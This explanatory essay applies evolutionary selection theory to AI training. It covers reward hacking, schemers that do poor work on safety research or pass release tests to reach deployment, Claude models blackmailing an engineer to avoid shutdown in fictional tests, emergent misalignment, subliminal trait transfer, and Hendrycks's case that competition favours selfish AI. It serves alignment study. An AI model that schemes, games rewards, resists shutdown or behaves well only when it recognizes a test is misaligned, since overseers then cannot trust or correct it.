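Many changes to a network barely affect its loss, just as many changes to a living thing barely affect its fitness. *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics* (Bauer, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes "sloppy" directions, along which a system's parameters can change a lot while its performance stays near the best possible. Some of these changes make no difference to what a network does. Others alter its behavior only on inputs that are missing from the training data, so the gradient along them is zero. A parameter with g = 0 still moves by about ασ√(T/B), in a direction that depends on the random seed.

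Systems with similar scores can differ in other ways. In Zhang's experiment, the original model with borrowed tokens solved 18.4% of the problems on a single attempt, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Given 256 attempts, it solved 67.5%, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

When several behaviors earn the same reward, the training method can still favor one of them. Natural policy gradient keeps their relative frequencies constant, but Barzdukas and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. They also trained a model to follow one of three policies on questions labeled by year. The model began with an 80% chance of refusing everything after 2024, a 15% chance of refusing everything after 2025, and a 5% chance of refusing everything after 2026. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled 2025. The last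 two policies answer those questions equally well, so they earn the same reward.

Under the plain equations, their ratio would grow from 3 to 1 to about 39 to 1 by the time the first policy had fallen to 1%. As this predicts, the trained model did well on questions from 2025 and poorly on questions from 2026. The test may exaggerate the effect, because it always took the model's most likely answer. The researchers built these policies in deliberately, so the experiment shows that this outcome is possible but not how common it is. The same problem could arise when different motives produce the same rewarded behavior.

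When several solutions have similarly low loss, inductive bias and the random seed determine which one a training run finds. If one solution is common among networks before reinforcement learning, or easier for the architecture to reach, most runs will probably arrive at it. If two are about equally easy to reach, runs with different seeds may end up with different ones. In both cases, a trait's compatibility with a low loss is not a reason to expect it.

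A developer can still select among the finished networks. In population-based training, which Borghi and colleagues model, several networks learn by gradient descent in parallel, and copies of the more successful ones replace others from time to time. A network's chance of being copied is proportional to e^F, where F is its score on a test that can differ from the training loss. A network that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 10.5% more likely to be copied, even if its lead comes from a trait that gradient descent did not affect.

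## Does selecting a behavior fix the motive behind it?

Training acts on an AI system's behavior, and different motives can lead to the same behavior. A coding assistant might write a correct program because the user needs one, or because correct programs earn reward. The program and the reward are the same in both cases.

### Selection of and selection for

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*, in a passage that *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with large holes in the top disc and smaller ones further down. Shaking it sorts the balls by size, and the smallest end up at the bottom. Suppose that all the smallest balls are green. There is then selection *of* green balls, because they collect at the bottom, but selection *for*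 small size, because their size got them there and a small red ball would have fallen just as far.

*From Toys to Games* applies the toy to linked traits in organisms. Two such traits can evolve together even though only one helps the organism survive or reproduce, which breeders call a correlated response. In AI training, reward plays the role of the holes, and a motive may be like the green paint, selected along with the behavior but not itself rewarded.

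The likely cause of a success depends on the mix of candidates tested. *Selective processes bring tag alongs but not always* repeats Nassim Taleb's argument that most traders who beat the market for a while have ordinary judgment and happened on a lucky strategy. Similarly, if you flip 1,000 fair coins ten times each, about one will land heads every time, and its next flip still has a 50% chance of landing heads. But if ten of the 1,000 coins have heads on both sides, about 11 will land heads every time, and each of those has a 91% chance of being two-headed. The test is equally strict in both cases, so the difference comes from the starting mix.

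### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model applies this reasoning to the motives of AI systems. It treats an AI's decisions as the combined result of many patterns of computation, each affecting some of the AI's actions. For example, one pattern might close every bracket opened in a program. A pattern has more influence the more differently the AI would act without it, and it gains influence when the behavior it causes gets it selected. A pattern's fitness is its expected gain in influence, and a generation is one training episode plus the update that follows. A motive is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a particular result.

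To work out which motives are fit, the model uses a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent that learns by reinforcement, a simplified version is

actions → tests passed and rater's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

The developer gives the agent programming tasks. The reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model (a second network that rates answers). Some of the test cases are wrong. The reward determines which patterns training strengthens. Those patterns shape what the AI does in deployment, and its actions there have long-term effects.

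A motive is fit if the actions that serve it also lead to selection, even if its goal plays no part in causing selection. Suppose an AI wants the training log to show a high reward. If it can only achieve this by passing more tests, the motive gains influence. If it can instead edit the log without changing the reward used in training, the edit does not increase the motive's influence. The motive's fitness therefore depends on what the AI is able to do.

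Fitness-seeking AIs pursue selection itself or something very close to it, such as reward. The exact target can affect how an AI behaves. Suppose developers test an AI by offering a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that seeks reward takes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. An AI that seeks lasting influence declines, because accepting would reveal that it is misaligned.

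A schemer performs well in training because it expects deployment to help it reach a further goal, such as gaining long-term power. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, but only in an AI that understands how its training works and plans accordingly. Scheming can also reduce fitness. The AI might deliberately do poor work on safety research, or mistake a developer's trap for a real opportunity and lose influence when the developers retrain it.

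The remaining possibility is a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests where there are tests and pleasing the rater where there is a rater. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained an AI that cheats on programming tasks but behaves well in conversation. Each narrow motive has to match the reward only in its own setting. Often none of them will suit a new kind of task, so training on very varied tasks should favor more general motives. But a few narrow motives may be enough if developers use only a few reward schemes.

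### Why stronger selection doesn't settle the matter

A capable AI of any of these kinds can earn full reward. Under the replicator equation, only a difference in reward changes the odds between two motives, so motives that earn equal rewards keep their starting proportions relative to each other however long training lasts. The table gives an example with invented starting shares of influence and a learning rate of 1, where the intended motive, doing what the user wants, earns slightly less than the others.

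| Motive | Reward | Share at the start | After 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.95 | 90% | 5.7% | almost zero |
| Patchwork | 1 | 8% | 75.4% | 80% |
| Reward-seeking | 1 | 1.9% | 17.9% | 19% |
| Scheming | 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1% |

Strong selection nearly eliminates the intended motive, but patchwork stays 80 times as common as scheming. To predict which fit motive an AI will have, we need to know the starting shares, or more generally the prior, meaning everything besides reward that makes one motive more likely than another. Real motives don't compete as separately as the rows of a table, because one network can contain several motives that share parameters. The prior is just as important in that case, but harder to estimate.

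Flawed rewards weaken the intended motive. When a test case is wrong, an AI that tries to pass tests will score higher than one that tries to write what the user needs. Developers can improve the rewards or finish training with good examples. They can also change the instructions to fit the rewards, a technique called inoculation prompting, by telling the AI during training that they only want it to pass the tests. Passing a wrong test is then no longer disobedient, so training doesn't weaken the motive to follow instructions.

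The intended motive can also survive training even if it has lower fitness than another motive. Training may end long before selection removes it. If an AI never tries a particular cheat, it gets no reward from that cheat, so training can't reinforce it. The AI may also develop a few narrow motives that get the reward the intended motive would miss, while the intended motive still governs most of its decisions.

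Developers select again when they test a finished model and decide whether to release it. This can distinguish between motives that produce the same behavior in training. A plain reward-seeker fails a test in which developers offer reward for harm. A schemer has a reason to pass, since it needs to reach deployment. Such tests could therefore favor good motives or well-hidden bad ones, depending on how much the developers can detect. If developers retrain the model until it passes, they may only teach it to behave well when it recognizes a test.

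The model has several acknowledged gaps. It treats one episode as typical of all of training, although an AI penalized for a clumsy cheat early on might never try the subtle version that would have earned reward. It leaves out notes that copies of an AI write to a shared memory, where a separate selection process could determine which ideas spread. Future AI systems might also design their successors' motives in such detail that reward explains little about them. Finally, the model does not cover reflection, although an AI that reasons at length about its own goals might revise them in ways that no reward favored.

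### Can we count the possible motives?

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed one way to estimate the prior in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. An AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. In that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, which he admits is "not especially principled". In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

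Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, but the network still generalized. Networks can represent the bad functions too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some networks that were almost perfect on their training data and close to chance on new data. Ordinary training started among many such solutions and reached 98.5% accuracy on the new data.

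This is a strong objection to counting functions or goals as though each were equally likely. Several replies to the essay, including one from the researcher Evan Hubinger, say that it counts the wrong things. Training adjusts parameters, and simple functions, like simple biomorphs, correspond to more parameter settings than complicated ones. If a network has n bits of storage and a function uses k of them, the remaining bits can take any value, which gives 2^(n − k) settings. A function that needs 20 fewer bits therefore has about a million times as many settings. Counting settings predicts that networks will generalize, so the parody doesn't apply to it.

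It doesn't follow that training will produce schemers. One reply suggests that "pursue whatever goal happens to be stored here" is a shorter specification than any particular good goal, but grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and networks have limited computation per step. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend toward functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply on a subtle cue. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems much too confident, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad doesn't tell us how likely scheming was to begin with, and their points about inductive bias are brief.

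Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a definite goal apart from its behavior. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, because in the wild either aim gets it the same food. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who answers that there is no exact inner aim to determine, and they think a system only needs to behave well in the situations it is likely to face. This works as long as the surroundings stay the same. But in a pond full of floating black seeds, a frog that can pick out flies will eat better than one that snaps at any dot, however we describe their goals.

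One of the replies to the essay cites an AI equivalent, an experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on video game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. The AI learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. Until then, wanting the coin and wanting to go right had produced the same behavior in training, so selection couldn't favor one over the other. Developers can't easily use the same fix to separate a schemer from an honest AI, because they would have to stage a situation where the AI could really get away with something.

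*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the more general point that a count means nothing without a sampling process. It illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

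A reader objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of sampling. The response was that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs regularly. Both sides agreed that counting provides some evidence, but that the details of training matter far more. Training networks and seeing what they turn into is therefore a better way to learn about the prior than counting.

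### What comes along with a narrow behavior

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes in response to prompts that didn't ask for them. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

The controls are the most informative part. Models trained to write secure code did not go wrong in this way, and neither did models trained to write insecure code for people who wanted it for teaching. Learning to write insecure code therefore led to different traits depending on whether the code implied that its writer was helping a class or harming a customer who trusted them.

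*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect in models from different makers and of different sizes, and even when researchers train only a tiny add-on to the network. The other traits a model picks up depend on the training data. Training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things.

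Researchers disagree about why narrow fine-tuning can produce general misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* describes later work in which different narrow fine-tunings led to a similar internal representation of general misalignment. The broad solution was more stable than a narrow one and had a lower loss. If that is right, general misalignment did not just happen to accompany the selected behavior, because training favored it over misbehavior in code alone.

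*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier training in good behavior. In the Price equation's terms, this would be a failure of transmission, not selection for a bad motive. The simplest version of this explanation is hard to reconcile with the controls, since training on secure code should wear away the earlier training too. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that supporters of each explanation used different code, data and models, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another.

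There is also some direct evidence for the role of the prior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. From this activity they could predict how well aligned the models' answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning. They also tried different learning schedules to look for a solution that fit the narrow data equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, and found no strong example.

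### Good behavior for the right reasons

If bad behavior in one area can spread, good behavior might too. Anthropic had a reason to test this because, in fictional scenarios, some of its Claude 4 models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training misbehavior like this out of Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

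They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a very similar temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted in every example, but now it tended to explain why. Training on these examples brought the rate down to about 3%.

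So two sets of examples with the same action had quite different effects, as in Betley's controls. But the sets differed in their wording as well as in the motive they implied, and the model learned to reproduce the whole text, including the explanations.

The researchers then wrote training conversations that were less like the test, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these helped as much as about 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. Much of the benefit came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

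In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training directly on temptations generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

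Kutasov and colleagues suspect that their earlier safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat, didn't prepare the model to act on its own, so it fell back on what it had absorbed about AI characters from fiction. The misbehavior was worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The developers used stories to change the model's prior about how AIs behave. They don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, and they can't fully explain why some of the methods work.

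Anthropic's later experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This pattern could come from a patchwork of motives, or from a general motive too weak to outweigh others in unfamiliar settings.

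Reading a model's written reasoning might help to tell these motives apart, but Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so his team is working on ways to read motives from a network's internal activity. If developers trained against those readings, they would be adding another filter, like an extra disc in Sober's toy, and a model might pass through it for a reason they hadn't intended.

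## What happens to traits when models train on model output?

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models wrote. Traits of the older model can pass to the newer one through that text, so models trained this way form lines of descent. A generation is one round in which a model writes text and its successor trains on it. Researchers have begun to test numerical predictions from population genetics on such lines.

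If a line of models receives no human text, its models tend to get worse. They lose rare words and facts first, and eventually produce little except what was most common. Researchers call this model collapse. Drift alone can remove the rare items, even without selection against them.

### Why rare items disappear first

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats what a model knows as a list of separate items, such as facts or ways of answering, each with a probability. The parent model produces n samples, and the child gives each item a probability equal to its share of those samples. Since nothing favors any item, this is exactly the Wright-Fisher process with s = 0. The population is the n samples, so the number of models in use doesn't matter.

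Diversity, H, is the chance that two samples drawn from a model are different items. Suppose you draw two samples from the child. There is a 1/n chance that both go back to the same training sample, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two samples from the parent. The expected diversity after t generations is therefore

E(Hₜ) = H₀(1 − 1/n)^t

With 200 samples per generation, diversity halves in about 138 generations. With a million samples, it halves in about 693,000, so overall diversity would barely change over any realistic number of generations.

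Rare items are much more likely to disappear. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) describes the same process with words as the items. A word with frequency p is missing from a new text of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. If a word appears once in a text of 100,000 words, it has a 37% chance of being missing from the next text of that length, and a model that only counts words can never bring it back.

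Riis tested this on about four million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The model wrote a replacement text, a new model learned from that text, and so on for 12 generations. Only 47% of the original distinct words and 21% of the distinct three-word sequences survived. Gilestro's formula gives a loss of just three millionths of overall diversity for a sample of four million over 12 generations, though it is only approximate here because words in running text aren't independent draws. Texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin gave similar results.

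Keeping some of the old text slows the loss. If each round replaces a randomly chosen fraction α of the M words, the effective population size, Ne, is M/[α(2 − α)]. Riis gives half this value, following the convention for diploid organisms. Replacing a quarter of the text each round makes Ne about 2.3 times M. At that rate, Doyle's text still had 86% of its words after 12 generations. But keeping old text doesn't change a word's chance of eventually disappearing. As with any neutral variant, that chance depends only on the word's starting share.

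Neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly, so Gilestro also trained small networks on data whose true frequencies he knew. Two kinds of network that generate sequences smoothed the frequencies, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts, but false items also persisted in their output. A network that generates images sharpened the frequencies, concentrating on the most common items, and collapsed faster. Its training data began with 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses). After 15 generations, each trained on the previous network's drawings, it drew only a single blurred shape.

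Adding one parameter to the Wright-Fisher model was enough to reproduce either bias. Both biases belong to the transmission term of the Price equation because they change the expected trait frequencies. Under sharpening, a trait can take over a line of models just because it was already common.

### How much real data does a line need?

Developers can counteract drift by adding real data to every generation, which Gilestro compares to immigration. Suppose each child trains on n samples from its parent and m from a real source with diversity H*. Diversity then settles where the loss from resampling equals the gain from the new samples:

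H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

When m is small compared with n, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. A line that receives one real sample per generation therefore settles at about two thirds of the source's diversity, and a line that receives ten settles at about 95%, whether the parent contributes 200 samples or two million. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing too much variety.

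The chance that a single rare item with frequency p appears at all among m real samples is a separate quantity, about 1 − e^(−mp). The table compares the two quantities for an item with a frequency of one in 10,000, assuming n is much larger than m.

| Real samples per generation | Share of diversity kept | Chance that the rare item is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
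| 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 99.998% | 95% |

With ten real samples per generation, a line of models looks healthy by the overall measure but receives the rare item only about once in 1,000 generations, and the next round of sampling may lose it again.

Real data about the item's own topic help much more. In Gilestro's simulation of 1,000 items in ten topics, using the whole budget of real data on one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when the same budget was spread over all ten. A developer who wants a model to keep admitting mistakes in some unusual situation therefore needs examples of that behavior in that situation, and a general mix of human writing may contain too few.

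The evidence from trained networks is less exact. Real data reduced collapse in every case Gilestro tried, but the image network needed about 10% real data to keep all 30 kinds of digit, while the exact model with n = 200 needed about 5% to keep 95% of its diversity. He also cites a finding that about 250 documents can teach a rare behavior to models of very different sizes, although the larger ones are trained on 20 times as much other text. That supports counting examples instead of measuring their share of the training data, but the finding concerns learning within one training run, so it doesn't test the formula for a line of models.

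### Publishing what is typical or what meets a standard

People and programs usually filter model output before another model learns from it. Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, which passes on whatever the models typically write, from normative publication, which favors text that meets a standard such as correctness or novelty.

Riis's models predict the next word from a few previous words, but they can also look several words ahead before choosing. Riis proved that under descriptive publication, the only stable texts are ones the same models could have written without looking ahead, so looking ahead then brings no benefit. Under normative publication, longer patterns can last if the standard requires them and a model with a short memory can't produce them alone. In a worked example with a five-symbol alphabet, the longer patterns had almost disappeared after 40 generations of descriptive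 publication, but settled at a stable level under normative publication.

Suppose models write mathematical proofs. If every proof goes into the next training set, later models learn which line usually follows which. If a proof checker rejects the invalid proofs, the last line of each remaining proof has to follow from the first, so the training text keeps a connection that spans the whole proof.

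According to a further theorem, a model that trains by predicting the next word will learn the word probabilities of the published text, as closely as its design allows. It therefore tends to write the kind of text the filter passes, even though the filter was never applied to its own output. Riis points out that this can do harm, because a filter that passes only finished work removes the failed attempts and corrections. A later model could become worse at noticing its own mistakes, although nobody selected against that ability.

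These theorems apply to models that count word sequences, and Riis doesn't claim that large language models follow the same equations. The normative result also covers only rules under which near misses have some chance of publication. With a strict cutoff, a small change in the text can change the published output abruptly.

A standard also has to come from outside the population. Gilestro simulated 60 agents for 80 generations, scoring each one partly on its true performance and partly on its agreement with the others. When he scored them only on agreement, they converged on a poor answer. He acknowledges that this was inevitable, since rewarding agreement produces agreement. The same would happen if a developer had models grade one another without checking their answers against anything else.

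### Predicting what a judge will do to a trait

In a five-week project, a researcher tested whether the breeder's equation could forecast how a language model's values change. The researcher fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates that did best, and the model then trained on those. The researcher varied the judge and the sources of the candidates and alternatives.

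Separate prompts measured the trait after every round. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's coding habits were, based on its own answers to three questions about them.

Two quantities describe a round of selection. Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates, and agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. Their product predicts the selection differential:

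S ≈ spread × agreement

If the spread is 0.4 and the agreement is 0.5, the answers the judge keeps should be about 0.2 above the average candidate. Breeders normally include a third factor for how strict the selection is. That factor is about 0.95 when the judge keeps the best two of six candidates from a bell curve, so leaving it out barely changes the estimate here. It would be about 2.5 if the judge kept only the best of 100.

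The product accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual selection differentials over 367 rounds. The model's next value was close to the average of the answers it had trained on, so heritability was about one. Using that average as the prediction gave a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

The researcher then forecast whole runs from the first round's measurements alone. The mean error in the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. Most of the change came in the first few rounds. The equation predicts this for a yes-or-no trait because selection depends on the spread, √(p(1 − p)), and reduces it as the answers become more alike. The spread falls from 0.5 when half the answers have the trait to 0.1 when 99% do.

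The forecasts were less accurate when agreement changed during a run. A judge's agreement depends on the candidates it evaluates, and training keeps changing those. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, some ended up with more of the trait and others with less, which a forecast based on the first round's agreement could not have predicted. A forecast with added random noise reproduced the spread of outcomes but could not predict the direction of an individual run. Its 80% prediction bands were slightly too wide, containing 89% of the final values.

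Changing either quantity also changed the outcome. In one run, the candidates had become nearly identical. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait began to change again. In another, the model's preference for risk had risen almost to the maximum, then fell after the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always picked the less risky answer. Each intervention was tried only once.

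This is encouraging evidence for the breeder's equation, but the conditions suited it. The judge's choices were visible, the loops were short, and each round trained the model directly to imitate the answers the judge had kept. Reinforcement learning may pass on less of a selected difference. The experiment also covered only two traits in two models of at most seven billion parameters, and one trait was only the model's description of itself.

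*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* makes a similar prediction from preference data used to train a real assistant, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The method compares the model's internal activity on preferred and rejected answers with directions that represent different values. Without training the model, it predicted which values would change most, with a rank correlation of 0.741. However, most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, which is probably what the method detected. Many apparent changes in values can therefore be correlated responses to one simpler change.

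### How faithfully do traits pass on?

If nobody selects among a model's answers, the selection differential is zero, and training on those answers should leave a trait roughly unchanged. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They gave a model one of these traits, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on its predecessor's output.

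The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples, a mystical tone lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Small samples gave erratic results, as drift would produce. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth round when training began with 26. In 270 trials that used documents instead of conversations, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale only 12 times. When a trait grew, the writing usually got worse, and one model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

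Roe and colleagues got a different result when they added selection through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, so every round favored whatever made the latest model different from the original. Traits often grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous network, but they mostly did not when each round restarted from the original network. A developer who keeps updating one model toward its own recent answers therefore runs a greater risk of amplifying its traits than one who uses those answers to train a new model from the original network.

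### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A trait can spread from one model to another through training data even after a developer deletes every example of it. This is called subliminal learning, and Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. When they asked the new model for its favorite animal, it often named the same one.

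Traits transfer best between closely related models. If a student model starts with the same parameters as its teacher, a small training step toward imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, can't make the student less like the teacher overall. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the relationship matters in small Pythia models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control student did. Among those, the median rise in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting parameters and saw their training data in different orders, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between models of different designs.

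Part of the signal is which numbers the teacher favors. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched the teacher's frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family.

Researchers disagree about how easily this could happen by accident. Most of the experiments train a small add-on to the network, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the original parameters unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained the whole network. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained a whole network, but their network had 160 million parameters and had not been trained as an assistant. Nief's group used assistants with four and seven billion parameters. The effect therefore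 doesn't require an adapter, although using one may matter a great deal in larger models.

The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a model that originally mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers did so in 50% after training. With the system prompt removed, the figure was only 13%.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait over ten generations of models. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model to prefer owls, and each copy began a separate series. Every later model was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The first models mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about animals, the next generation in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls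 in none of its 300 answers.

After the first step, the lines lost about 10% of the remaining trait per generation. A rare trait lost at that rate needs a selective advantage of about 11% per generation to keep its frequency. At the first step's loss rate of 44%, it would need about 80%. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because they produced many usable number lists, so inheritance was probably better here than in a typical line. Eight models trained identically except for the random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A trait that looks identical in two models can therefore have very different chances of reaching the next generation.

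The trait can also persist without appearing in a model's answers. Without the usual system prompt, none of the tenth-generation models mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but their internal activity had still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model's activity made the original model mention owls, also without the system prompt. At the strongest setting, it did so in 19% of its answers, averaged over the three lines. Measuring heritability only from answers given without the system prompt would therefore have missed the trait.

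### Models with more than one parent

Developers can also merge two models by averaging their parameters. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin's theory, saying that blending would halve a rare useful variant at every cross until selection had nothing left to act on. Biologists later found that parents pass on genes whole. But his objection does apply to merged models, because averaging two parents halves any change that only one of them has.

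Merging can still combine useful skills. Gilestro trained three copies of a small language model, each on a different kind of easy task. The merged model answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% for its best parent. On harder tasks, a larger merged model only matched its best parent, at 41%. Sending each question to the specialist for that task gave 50%, because the specialists' skills had not been diluted by merging.

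In a longer experiment, three lines of models each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Lines that merged every generation did well at first, then fell from 65% accuracy to 27%. Lines that never merged reached 80%, and lines that could skip a merge when it lowered their test score reached 79%. Gilestro also tried selection, replacing the worst line with a copy of the best after each generation. This raised average accuracy early on but hardly changed the final level, because every line would learn all six skills anyway.

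Merging failed most clearly when the parent models had learned opposite ways of answering the same questions. Models that had trained for longer on different tasks still merged well. Across 39 pairs, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted the damage from merging moderately well (rank correlation 0.45), but the distance between their parameters did not.

These experiments tested skills, not values or motives, but averaging works the same way on any change in the parameters. Merging a deceptive model with an honest one would halve whatever changes made the first deceptive, and the merged model might or might not still be deceptive. If both models got the trait from the same earlier model, averaging would leave it intact.

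## Does competition between developers favor selfish AI?

Competing developers decide which models to merge, retrain or drop. Hendrycks argues that this competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish. Most of his critics accept that some kind of selection occurs but dispute which traits it favors.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks relies on three premises: AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, competition weakens people's control over what AI systems are like, and natural selection tends to produce selfish traits.

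Few people dispute that Lewontin's conditions hold. The evidence that competition weakens developers' control over AI is mainly historical. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself. Language models learned from huge amounts of text, and developers discovered some of their abilities, such as explaining how to build a bomb, only after release. Hendrycks thinks developers accepted each loss of control because the new systems performed better.

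In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Hendrycks expects companies to give up control gradually to the AI they use. In his example, a chief executive lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then spend money. Months pass without an error, so checking its work looks wasteful, and rivals that check less get ahead. Governments could face the same choice in a war. Leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they thought the alternative was certain defeat.

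These examples are invented, but Hendrycks also gives a real one. Social media companies discontinue recommendation algorithms that don't hold people's attention and keep and refine those that do, which favors addictive algorithms.

Hendrycks supports the premise about selfishness by comparing two AI agents. One is ordered never to break the law, and the other is ordered not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and it can also commit a crime when that would be profitable and nobody would notice. Hendrycks infers that the second agent will usually do better. But extra options only help an agent that uses them well. If the agent misjudges the risk and its owner pays a large fine, the owner will probably replace it.

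### What does "selfish" mean here?

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often to the detriment of others. The agent doesn't have to intend this. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in this sense, because the sting protects relatives that carry much of the same information. So is an AI system that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed, or one so charming that people object to switching it off. For simplicity, he also calls AI systems selfish if they help one another but not humans.

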